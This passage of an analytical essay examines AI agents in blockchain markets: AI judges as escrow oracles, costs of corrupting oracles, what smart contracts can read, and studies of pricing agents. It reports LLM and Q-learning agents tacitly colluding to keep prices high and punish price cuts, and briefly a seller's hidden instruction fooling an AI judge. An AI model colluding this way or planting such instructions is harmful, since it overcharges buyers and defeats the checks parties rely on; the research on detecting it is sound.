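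Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information available before UMA's decision. The models agreed with the final vote in 71 to 90 percent of cases. This measures agreement with the token holders, so a model would score higher if it repeated their mistakes. Kota's answers come from a professional team and are a better standard, though they are still judgements. Both studies used models now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better. But both asked about public events, where the judge could consult news reports that neither party had written, and neither study tested a judge on work from a seller trying to deceive it.

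How much deception matters depends on whether it lets bad work pass the judge more often than good work. Suppose a judge is right 83 times in 100 on good and bad translations alike. By the earlier bond condition, honest work would be more profitable than cheating even without a bond, although an honest seller would lose its fee on 17 jobs in 100. But if a hidden instruction got bad work past the judge 90 times in 100, cheats would fail on only 10 jobs in 100, and no bond, however large, could make honest work the better choice.

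### What it costs to corrupt an oracle

An oracle is safe only if corrupting it costs more than it yields. Liu and colleagues state this condition for a jury whose members put money at risk. Let G be the gain from a false verdict, *a* the share of votes that decides the outcome, and S the total stake behind the vote. Attackers must control at least *a* × S, and they lose it if someone later proves the verdict false. The attack doesn't pay if this amount is at least G, so S must be at least G divided by *a*.

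Suppose a false verdict is worth $130,000 and needs 65 percent of the votes to pass. The total stake must be at least $200,000. If it were only $150,000, the attackers would risk $97,500 to gain $130,000 and come out $32,500 ahead.

The calculation assumes that the attackers lose their stake. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so those who pass a false verdict lose nothing directly. The main deterrent is that their tokens may fall in value once people stop trusting the system. *SoK* warns that a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper. Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review that could confiscate the stake behind a false verdict. Their security proof assumes that somebody always appeals a manipulated result and that the reviewer always rules correctly, so the parties still have to trust a final authority.

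They also compared the condition with Polymarket's history, using the money bet on each market to estimate the possible gain. Of 3,029 disputed markets, only 24 (under one percent) needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had available, but these included markets where the rewards for cheating were especially large.

Money at risk can overstate what an attacker could steal. *STAKESURE* (2024) gives the example of Ethereum, which secures hundreds of billions of dollars in assets with a stake in the tens of billions. Ethereum has kept running safely despite that gap because even a successful attacker could not simply take everything. The possible gain is easier to estimate for an escrow contract. It is the fee and any bond in dispute, plus whatever the attacker can earn outside the contract from a false verdict.

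The larger problem is that many contracts can share the same voters. Suppose voters with a total stake of $1 million judge translation jobs, and a decision again takes 65 percent of the votes. Corrupting a decision puts $650,000 at risk, which nobody would do for a single $100 fee. But if 10,000 such escrows are open at once, false verdicts on all of them would release $1 million. The attackers can lose the same stake only once, so the attack could be profitable even though each contract looks safe by a wide margin when its parties consider it alone.

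*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) studies this for services that share validators, the parties who put up the stake. In one example, three validators can together corrupt four services, gaining 4 units and losing 3. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (2025) shows that the gap between gain and loss can keep growing as more services join. In its example with *m* services, one validator can gain *m* while losing a stake of only about 1.

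Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that a safety margin limits losses. If every possible attack costs at least 10 percent more than it yields, a sudden loss of 0.1 percent of the total stake can lead to a final loss of no more than 1.1 percent. Liu and colleagues' design would also accept no new cases once the existing ones had used up the shared stake. Both remedies require somebody to add up everything that depends on the oracle. The oracle's operators can count the requests they receive, but they may miss side bets and contracts that reuse a published verdict. The two parties to a translation job can see even less, since their contract shows only their 100 dollars and the oracle they chose.

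An AI judge may have no stake to lose, so the cost of corrupting it is the cost of finding words that fool it. The same words may work on every contract that uses the same model. If finding them costs $5,000 and each bad translation saves the seller $60 of work, the attack becomes profitable with the 84th job.

Even an incorruptible oracle that never made a mistake would answer only the question it received. Each verdict concerns one deal, so its verdicts on the twelve translation sellers would be the same whether or not they had a single owner.

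## Why does a contract not see the market around it?

The escrow contracts that pay translation sellers cannot search the ledger of the public blockchain they run on for signs that several sellers have one owner. A contract's code has a short list of instructions for obtaining data, and none of them searches the ledger. Anyone outside the blockchain can download the ledger and search it.

Contracts cannot read the whole ledger, even when it is public. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which AI agents write smart contracts to govern their joint work. It argues that any principal could reconstruct the full network of services and tasks, because the public ledger records every link. A principal with a copy of the ledger and time to analyse it could do this, but a contract in that economy could not do so before releasing a payment.

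### What running code can read

Most developers write Ethereum contracts in the language Solidity. The table draws mainly on Solidity's *Units and Globally Available Variables*, which lists the data a contract can obtain while it runs.

| Information | Can the contract's code read it? |
|---|---|
| The contract's own stored records | Yes |
| The caller's address, and the data and money that came with the call | Yes |
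| The current block's number, time and a few similar values | Yes |
| Any address's code and its balance in ether, Ethereum's own currency | Yes, if the code has the address |
| Another contract's records | Only what that contract offers through a function open to outside callers |
| Hashes of recent blocks | Yes, for the last 256 blocks |
| Event logs | No |
| Past transactions | No, unless the contract kept its own record of them |
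| Other blockchains, websites and private agreements | No, unless someone reports them |

A contract cannot read event logs, even those it wrote itself, as Secureum's *2.9 Events* points out. Stored records, like logs, are easier to read from outside the blockchain. A person who runs one of the network's computers can inspect everything a contract has stored, but another contract gets only what the first one's public functions return.

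A block hash is a fingerprint of a batch of transactions and does not contain the transactions. The last 256 blocks cover a little under an hour. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-2935* specifies a system contract that keeps 8,191 hashes, about a day's worth. A contract can use these hashes to check a proof about past data, but somebody has to choose the data and send it in.

An escrow contract on Ethereum would need an oracle to report a sale on another blockchain, a discount that two agents agreed on by private message, or the fact that two addresses have the same owner.

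### Why a contract cannot keep watch

A contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction. A rule such as "stop trading if prices double within an hour" therefore takes effect only when someone calls the contract that contains it, and members of a price-fixing ring have no reason to do so.

Whoever makes the call also pays for the gas. In a teaching example from Czech Technical University, borrowing one item from a simple lending contract uses 72,628 units of gas. If a contract queried 10,000 other contracts and each query used 5,000 units, the survey would use 50 million units, nearly 700 times as much as borrowing the item. The network also limits the gas in each block, so a large enough survey could not run in one transaction, however much the caller paid.

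The buyer of a 100-dollar translation would have to pay for this survey, while most of the benefit would go to other buyers. Few people would therefore pay to query every contract in the market, even if every query returned accurate data.

### Two markets with the same local view

A contract's local view is everything it can read when it runs. Let *w* be the true state of a market, including who owns what, and let *v*(*w*) be one contract's local view of it. The contract applies a fixed rule *r* to that view, so its action is *r*(*v*(*w*)). If another state *w′* gives the contract the same view, it must take the same action in both.

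A better rule would not help, because the argument holds for every rule, including one written by a very capable AI system. A longer memory would not help either, because a contract's stored records come from its earlier views, and if those views were the same in both markets, so are the records. Adding more contracts changes nothing if each has the same view in both markets and they can exchange only what they already have.

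Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the market shares in percent. The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. If ten sellers of translations each have 10 percent of sales, the correct HHI depends on who owns them.

| Owners of the ten sellers | Calculation | HHI by owner | HHI by address |
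|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different principals | 10 × 10² | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One principal owns three, seven others own one each | 30² + 7 × 10² | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Two principals own five each | 2 × 50² | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| One principal owns all ten | 100² | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If the sellers post the same prices and deliver the same work in all four cases, every escrow contract receives the same calls from the same addresses. A single escrow contract has no data on the other sellers' sales, so it could not calculate even the last column. A marketplace contract that handled every sale could calculate it, but the result would be 1,000 in all four cases.

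A rule based on that figure can make matters worse. Suppose the marketplace charges a higher fee to any address with more than 25 percent of sales. A principal with the whole market can avoid the fee by splitting its sales equally among four addresses. *Ethereum accounts*, part of Ethereum's documentation, says that creating an account costs nothing. The fee would then fall only on large sellers that had not split their sales.

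Requiring a bond from each address does not solve this either. With a bond of 1,000 per seller, a principal with ten sellers pays 10,000 but also collects ten sellers' revenue, so its burden relative to sales is the same as that of a principal with one seller. The bond does deter people from creating addresses that never sell anything.

The argument holds strictly only when the two views are identical. In practice, a common owner may leave traces, such as funding all ten addresses from one account or changing all ten prices in the same second. An analyst outside the blockchain can use these traces to guess which addresses have the same owner. A contract could react only to traces in its own view, and an owner who had read the contract's published rules would know which ones to avoid.

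### One balance, ten lenders

A contract can also receive accurate data and still fail to detect a risk. Suppose a borrower has 100 dollars in a stablecoin at one address and asks ten lenders for 80 each. Every lender's contract reads the borrower's balance from the stablecoin's contract and lends only if it is at least 100. All ten checks succeed because the borrower does have 100, even though the loans total 800.

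The borrower now owes 800. If it loses the borrowed money and the lenders divide the original 100, each gets back 10 of its 80. If the borrower had left the loans at the same address, the check would have been even more reassuring, because the tenth lender would have found a balance of 820, of which 720 was borrowed.

The same 100 can also make ten borrowers appear financially sound. Its owner moves it from one address to the next, and at each address a different lender's contract confirms the required balance.

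The lenders can solve both problems by locking the borrower's 100 instead of just checking that it is there. Each contract requires 100 as collateral, which the lender may keep if the borrower fails to repay. In the sample token contract in *Anatomy of smart contracts*, a transfer fails unless the sender's balance covers it. After moving its 100 into the first lender's contract, the borrower has a balance of zero and cannot lock the same money in the second. It needs 1,000 to borrow from all ten lenders.

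A lender whose own contract holds 100 in collateral does not need to know how many other loans the borrower has taken, because the token contract prevents anyone from spending the same money twice. For the same reason, the translator with twenty jobs needed twenty separate bonds.

This arrangement burdens the borrower, which has to lock up 1,000 to receive 800. That may suit an agent that wants to keep one kind of token while borrowing another, but it is useless to an agent that borrows because it has no money.

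Whether 1,000 is more than necessary depends on whether the obligations can all come due together. If the borrower might fail to repay all ten loans, the lenders need something close to that amount. But suppose an agent takes ten bets, each of which obliges it to pay 100 if a different one of ten cities is chosen to host a championship. Only one city can win, so the agent can never owe more than 100. Someone who could examine all ten bets would ask for 100, but ten separate contracts would each lock 100, leaving 900 idle. At 5 percent interest, that would cost the agent 45 a year.

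*A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in Intermediated Trade* (2025) studies dealer markets, as Aronoff and Townsend's work does. Its contract takes the traded assets into escrow, and the paper claims that this arrangement imposes no informational requirements on any of the agents. But the contract still needs reports from the dealers, and if the assets are at banks rather than on a blockchain, the banks have to report that they have received them.

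### Archegos and the banks

Financial firms faced the ten-lender problem long before anyone proposed AI agents as traders. In an over-the-counter market, two parties deal directly instead of through an exchange, and neither automatically learns what the other has promised elsewhere. In a 2014 model by the economists Viral Acharya and Alberto Bisin, each new promise makes a trader more likely to default on its earlier ones, but the new partner cannot set a price that reflects the trader's total position. Traders therefore take on too much risk. A central clearing house that records all positions can make the price depend on the total.

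The best-known example is Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It had made large bets on a small group of shares through total return swaps with several banks. In a total return swap, a bank takes a deposit from its client and passes on the gains and losses of a share, which the bank usually buys itself as protection. Each bank knew its own position with Archegos but not the total across all the banks. When some of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more money. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

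Some of the banks asked Archegos about its other positions. In 2024, a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud after prosecutors argued that the firm had lied to its banks about its portfolio. A lender that relies on a borrower's own account of its debts therefore has little protection against the riskiest borrowers.

Locked collateral would have prevented Archegos from using the same deposit twice, but the banks already held deposits and the shares they had bought. Every bank held the same few shares, so the price fell as they sold, and those that sold late lost far more than those that sold early. The value of collateral can depend on how many others hold the same asset and will have to sell it at the same time, and locking the asset in a contract does not reveal this.

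Even a large bank, with lawyers, analysts and the power to refuse a client, can face this difficulty, so it is not peculiar to software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can examine and control the whole system. Once its agents deal with strangers on public infrastructure, failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

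### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied the limits of mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. An escrow contract handles calls in much the same way, carrying out those that fit its rules and rejecting the rest.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

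1. It is possible to judge each run of the program alone, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens. "Never pay twice for the same job" is an example. The contract records that it has paid and rejects any later request for the same payment.

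A limit on an average does not qualify. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a program whose average running time must be three seconds. Similarly, suppose a marketplace wants translations to cost no more than 100 on average over a year. A sale at 120 in March need not break the rule, because a sale at 80 in April could make up for it. The marketplace contract could instead enforce a rule that the average so far must never exceed 100, but that rule is stricter and would block the March sale if no cheaper one had come before it.

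Rules about correlation fail for a different reason. Schneider shows that a monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule that no information flows from one part of a program to another. Determining whether one value depends on a second requires knowing what would have happened if the second had been different, which a single run does not show.

Schneider's reasoning about programs also applies to collusion. Suppose all ten translation sellers raise their price from 100 to 130 in the same week. They may have agreed to, or the computing service they all use may have become more expensive. Telling these apart requires knowing what each seller would have charged if the others had kept their prices at 100. A monitor could not determine this from even a complete record of sales and owners. It would need other evidence, such as the sellers' costs or messages, and would still make some errors.

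A limit on concentration is easier to enforce than a ban on collusion. "No principal may ever have more than 30 percent of sales" is a safety property, so a monitor that knew every sale and every owner could enforce it. An ordinary contract fails only because it lacks that data. Better information could therefore, in principle, solve the problem of hidden ownership completely, but it would only make a correct judgement about collusion more likely.

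Schneider also mentions that a system can get around the correlation result by enforcing a stricter rule that happens to prevent the unwanted behaviour. For example, it can stop a program from leaking a file by forbidding it to send any messages after reading the file, although most of those messages would have been harmless. A marketplace could likewise cap the price of a translation at 110. The cap would stop a cartel from charging 130, but it would also shut out an honest seller whose costs were 115. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how common cartels and high-cost sellers are, which the contract cannot measure.

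Basin et al. (2012) describe later models in which the monitor can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the program. Such a monitor is closer to a smart contract, which can pay out money and take bonds, but it can still respond only to the steps it observes.

Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce each one's rule and nothing more, so together they do not monitor the whole. Suppose a principal gives its agent ten account contracts, each with a spending limit of 50 dollars a day. All ten contracts can enforce their limits while the agent spends 500 dollars a day. If the principal wants a total limit of 50, it has to put all the money under one contract's control.

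### Exchanges and lending pools

Some contracts serve thousands of users and can keep records across them. An exchange contract can record every trade it handles. In a lending pool, many lenders deposit money in one contract, and borrowers take loans from it against collateral. The pool can track how much it has lent in total and how much each address owes.

Combining many deals in one contract can save a great deal of collateral, because the contract's local view then includes the relevant facts. If the ten lenders pooled their money, the pool could compare a borrower's total debt with that borrower's total collateral. If one contract handled all ten bets on the host city, it could lock 100 instead of 1,000, because only one bet can pay out.

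If two lending pools each made half the loans, each pool's contract would have only a partial total. Their programmers could have each contract check a borrower's loans in the other before lending, and Solidity lets a contract verify that the other is running the expected code. But this works only for pools whose addresses the programmers have supplied. A contract has no instruction for listing all the other contracts on the blockchain, so it would miss a pool that opened yesterday. It would also miss any loan on another blockchain or in an ordinary bank account.

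A large contract may not even be able to read its own history. Storing records where the code can read them is expensive, and *Events and logs*, from the documentation of Besu, a program that runs Ethereum's network, recommends logs as a cheaper place for data such as a contract's past transfers. A marketplace contract that logs each sale but stores no running totals cannot work out its sellers' market shares later, although anyone outside can do so from the logs, so its programmers have to decide in advance which totals are worth paying to store.

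A contract also keeps its totals by address. The sample token contract in *Anatomy of smart contracts* stores balances in a table that links each address to an amount, with no column for the owner. A lending pool might limit each address to 10 percent of its loans to avoid depending on one borrower. A principal with ten addresses could still take out all the loans, and the pool's records would show ten borrowers with equal loans.

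Ruan and Zhang try to fill this gap by giving their agent economy a registrar that ties every agent to a responsible person. If the registrar recorded the owners correctly, a contract that read its records could distinguish a market with ten owners from a market with one. The pool could then limit each owner instead of each address. But the pool would depend on the registrar as an escrow contract depends on its oracle, and a principal that wanted to stay hidden would try to register its ten agents under ten other people's names.

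## What harm can arise while every contract is kept?

Even if the registrar gets every name right and the ten translation sellers have ten different owners, the sellers can still overcharge their buyers while every escrow contract pays out as written. They can do this through tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices or outputs away from the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

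Competition law often can't reach this conduct either. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so courts usually want evidence that the firms communicated, as Dorner explains in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). Dorner also quotes the judge Stephen Breyer's point that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

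### How punishment keeps prices high

Suppose two translators share ten jobs a week. Each job costs them 60 and the competitive price is 100, but both charge 130.

1. At 130, each gets five jobs and earns 5 × (130 − 60) = 350 a week.
2. If one cuts its price to 120, it gets all ten jobs and earns 10 × (120 − 60) = 600, a gain of 250.
3. The other responds by charging 100 for the next two weeks. The first has to follow, and each earns 5 × (100 − 60) = 200 a week.
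4. The first translator has lost 150 in each of those weeks, or 300 in total, so the cut cost it more than it gained.

The threat works only on a seller that cares about later weeks and expects the other seller to respond. If it works perfectly, neither seller ever cuts its price, and the sales records show only that both prices stayed at 130.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn this behaviour by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects the table after seeing the result. Two such programs sold competing products in a simulated market. They had no instruction to collude, no way to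 send messages and no knowledge of the market.

Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but it remained substantial with three or four.

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which few real markets would allow. Calvano and colleagues warn that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than far-sighted ones. Programs without memory cannot punish rivals, so these had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy rather than learned to collude.

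### Language models as sellers

Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put two copies of the same model in charge of two firms that could each make the same two goods. In their main setting, one good cost each firm 40 a unit to make and the other cost 50, but the cheaper good was different for each firm. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale.

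If each firm chose its best output given the other's, both goods would sell for about 63 and each firm would earn about 1,444 a round. If the firms divided the markets, with each acting as a monopolist in the good it makes more cheaply, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800. A firm could then gain up to 200 more in a single round by entering the other's market. But if that led both firms back to competition, it would earn 356 less in every later round than under the division.

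In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with the whole market for one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73 percent of its competitive level. Firms never re-entered a market they had left. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, but agents that were just sticking to a plan would have behaved the same way. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, which is efficient if each firm makes the good it can produce more cheaply, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

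Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, also found that language-model firms held back output. Prices peaked at twice the competitive level according to the body of the paper, though the abstract's wording implies three times. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tuning the agents' prompts for profit made their collusion more stable, and that it carried over to unfamiliar markets.

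These experiments mostly pair similar agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied the agents, running each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They ran most agents on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to value future profits and short-sighted ones to consider only the current round.

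| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3%, without settling |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8%, without settling |

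Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller raised the price, so another competitor doesn't always help buyers. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. A market with agents from many developers may therefore be fairly safe, but one where most sellers rent the same model and give it similar instructions would be more like the second row of the table.

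### Testing for punishment

The agents in such experiments may be punishing price cuts. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues, in which language-model sellers appeared to avoid cutting prices partly to avoid retaliation. The evidence was what the agents wrote and how their prices moved together.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested the threat directly. They copied a running market, including each agent's history and the settings that control its random choices. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for one round, often by 10 percent, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original. Even a rival that seeks only the highest profit in the current round will lower its price by roughly 30 to 45 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as enforcement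 only if it was larger than that and the cut was unprofitable.

When a seller cut its price, Q-learning programs punished it with a cut 1.3 times as large, and that seller lost money. Of nine language-model setups that received only a prompt, only the one using GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one. In a separate simulated market for trading an asset, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the competitive level.

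The researchers also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. After training against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to respond to cuts. After training against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match cuts. When each version met a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An observer who saw every price and sale could not have told the two pairs apart. Yet a 10 percent price cut was profitable against the first version but unprofitable against the second in four of nine training runs.

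Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should measure prices, since high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. Prices are the right measure of harm, but punishment affects how long the harm lasts. A new seller can break an unenforced high price by undercutting it, while a price enforced by punishment may survive the attempt. Current evidence suggests that enforced collusion among language models is possible but uncommon. However, the tests cover few models with long reasoning and no agents with the tools and long memories that a business might give them.

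To identify tacit collusion, an observer would need to know each seller's prices over time and compare them with the competitive price, which depends on the seller's costs and the demand it faces. The observer would also need to know how each seller would respond if a rival cut its price, because the threat of punishment can't be seen while prices stay steady.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, show how an auditor could get this last piece of information by querying a fixed pricing program. Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price. The auditor asks what the programs would do after each of the nine possible pairs of prices. In one competitive example, all nine pairs lead straight to low prices. In a collusive example, seven of the nine lead first to a round of low prices, which is the punishment, and then to high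 prices.

The method needs no sales records or estimate of the competitive price. In larger simulations with Q-learning programs, three measures of this pattern correlated with the usual index of collusion at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. The method can miss collusion in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested it on Q-learning programs, not on language models. An escrow contract could not use it, because the contract receives a price but has no access to the program that chose it.

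### Two bidders with the same model

Each agent's prices can also look competitive while the other side of the market loses money. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two agents bid for an item, and each bids 10 dollars half the time and 6 dollars the other half. If their bids are independent, at least one agent bids 10 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 9 dollars on average. If they always bid the same amount, each agent's own bids look the same as before, but the seller receives 10 dollars half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average.

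The size of the loss depends on the correlation between the bids, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. In this example, the seller receives 9 minus the correlation. If the bidders took turns bidding high, the correlation would be −1 and the seller would always receive 10, so bidders pay less when they bid alike.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this effect in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. Suppose a regulator examines one bidder's history with a test that wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest bidders. If a coordinated bidder's history has the same statistical properties as an honest one's, the test will accuse 5 percent of coordinated bidders too. Collecting more of the same history doesn't help, for the same reason that a contract can't distinguish two markets when it receives identical data from both.

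Firms could arrange this deliberately without exchanging messages during the auctions. If they share a secret key, each can combine it with the auction's public number to calculate the same random-looking value and shift its bid accordingly. It could also happen by accident if firms rent the same model and give it the same public data. The disguise works only if the shared influence is new in every auction. If it persists, each bidder's own bids will follow a pattern over time that a single-bidder test can find.

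This conduct is less stable than a cartel that punishes cheats. Xu and colleagues show that a bidder that understood the shared influence could earn more by following it less closely, and that if all bidders kept adjusting in this way, they would return to competitive bidding. The danger is greatest when the bidders don't know that their bids are linked, because then they have no reason to adjust. Bidding alike also benefits the group only under certain conditions, and can leave it worse off if, for example, an outsider always bids the same amount.

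To test whether real models behave this way, the researchers created 60 agents by giving each of 20 models three different prompts. The agents bid in simulated auctions, with 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers estimated how much of each bid the item's features explained, then measured the correlation in what remained.

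At a temperature of 0.3, two agents with the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, while agents with different models had almost none. The correlation shrank as temperature rose, so raising the temperature might be an easy remedy. But a correlation of 0.053 would cost the seller in the example only about five cents on an average price of nine dollars. Under the researchers' strictest method, the same-model correlation was clearly above zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment is evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

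### Twenty-four days of Ethereum auctions

The same study looked for linked bids in a real market. Specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and bid to have their block added to the ledger. The seller is the proposer, the network participant whose turn it is to add a block. Services called relays pass the bids along and publish them. Xu and colleagues collected 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days.

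A test that compares two bidders can detect what a single-bidder test misses. The researchers again relied mainly on the correlation between the parts of two bidders' bids that public information doesn't explain. In simulations where honest bidders act independently, this test has a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 after 200 auctions and about 0.022 after 20,000.

Honest builders' bids on Ethereum are far from independent. Even among pairs of builders with no known common operator, 5 percent had correlations above 0.81. Excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same moment lowered that cutoff to 0.50. A regulator who wants to accuse no more than 5 percent of honest pairs must therefore set the threshold for suspicion somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. Researchers estimate that five builders bidding alike could take about 4.6 percent of proposers' revenue with a correlation of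 only 0.50.

More data does not solve this. For the 55 pairs with the longest shared records, increasing the number of auctions from 100 to 3,000 reduced the correlation that chance alone might produce from 0.15 to 0.03, but the highest observed correlations hardly changed, going from 0.91 to 0.89. The longer records confirm that many builders' bids really do move together.

The pairwise test is better at finding builders that have the same operator. With a cutoff of 0.80, it found 23 of the 24 known pairs and flagged about 5 percent of the others. The known pairs come from only six operators, so its accuracy elsewhere is uncertain. The test also can't distinguish a conspiracy from lawful common ownership. Five of the most suspicious pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but each pair belonged to a single operator.

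Xu and colleagues therefore propose counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. Using one day of data, they calculated the HHI, an index of market concentration, from how often each builder had the highest bid. The index was 655 for 40 bidding identities. When they grouped these into 23 operators, it rose to 2,277, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

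The study measured a small link between AI agents in a laboratory. It also measured a much larger background of linked bids in Ethereum's market, but builders there set their bids with ordinary software rather than language models, so the study has not observed AI agents bidding alike in a real auction. The two results suggest that a link as weak as the laboratory one would go unnoticed in a market like Ethereum's.

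An observer looking for this harm would need both bidders' offers in the same auctions, including the losing ones, and the public information available to the bidders at the time. It would also need to know who owns each bidder and which model each one uses. An auction contract that receives every bid openly could store the bids and calculate their correlation, at some cost in gas, but the bids would not show which model produced them.

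### How forced sales cause more forced sales

Agents can also do harm by selling at the same time, even if none of them gains from it. Many lending pools liquidate, or sell, a borrower's collateral when its value falls too close to the debt. Each sale protects a lender but also pushes down the price, as the banks' sales of Archegos's shares did. The lower price can then trigger the next sale.

Suppose a token trades at 100 and three agents have each deposited 1,000 tokens as collateral for a loan. If the collateral's value falls below 150 percent of the loan, the agent's contract sells all of it, repays the lender and returns what is left to the agent. Each such sale lowers the token's price by 6.

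| Borrower | Loan | Sale begins below |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64,000 | 96 |
| B | 60,000 | 90 |
| C | 56,000 | 84 |

Bad news now takes the price from 100 to 95.

1. In the first round, the price is below A's limit of 96. The contract sells A's tokens, and the price falls from 95 to 89.
2. In the second round, the price is below B's limit of 90. The contract sells B's tokens, and the price falls from 89 to 83.

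C's limit is 84, so its collateral will be sold next. The news justified a fall of 5 percent, but two rounds of sales have increased it to 17 percent. B would have kept its tokens if A's contract had not sold first. Yet A and B had agreed to these terms, and the sales raised more than enough to repay both lenders.

If many agents used the same model to decide how much to borrow, their limits might be close together, and a small fall in prices could reach many of them at once. Agents that tried to sell just before their limit would only start the process earlier. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a related danger in an electricity grid scenario, where herding by trading agents makes the market volatile.

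### March 2020 and October 2025

MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, suffered this kind of harm on 12 March 2020. Its users locked up ether as collateral to borrow DAI, a dollar stablecoin. As fear of the pandemic spread through financial markets, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value in a day. The contracts began to auction borrowers' collateral, relying on automated bidders to pay a fair price.

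So many people were trying to move money that the network became congested and fees soared. Many bidding programs could not get their transactions through, or ran out of DAI. In some auctions, a few bidders faced no competition and won ether worth about $8 million for almost nothing. Borrowers who had expected to get back whatever remained after the debt and a penalty were paid received nothing. MakerDAO had to sell new tokens of its own to cover a shortfall of about $5 million.

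The auction contracts followed their rule, which was to sell to the highest bidder when time ran out, so an audit that checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong. The failures were in the bidding programs, the network's capacity and the designers' assumption that several bidders would always turn up.

The crash of 10 October 2025 was much larger. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply within hours after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass counted more than 19 billion dollars in forced closures of traders' positions in one day. That figure includes the borrowed money in those positions, so it overstates what the traders lost. It also doesn't show how much of the fall came from forced sales and how much from the news.

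Several contract-based systems appear to have worked as designed. Aave, a large lending pool, sold about 180 million dollars of collateral automatically. Hyperliquid, an exchange on its own blockchain, closed some profitable positions because the losing side could no longer pay. Its rules allowed the closures, but they hurt traders who were using those positions to offset losses elsewhere.

The clearest failure was at Binance, an exchange run by a company. Some of its customers had used USDe, a token designed to stay near one dollar, as collateral. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral at its own market price, so it closed positions that a price drawn from more exchanges would have kept open. It later paid customers about 283 million dollars in compensation. A smart contract with the same price source would have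 closed the same positions.

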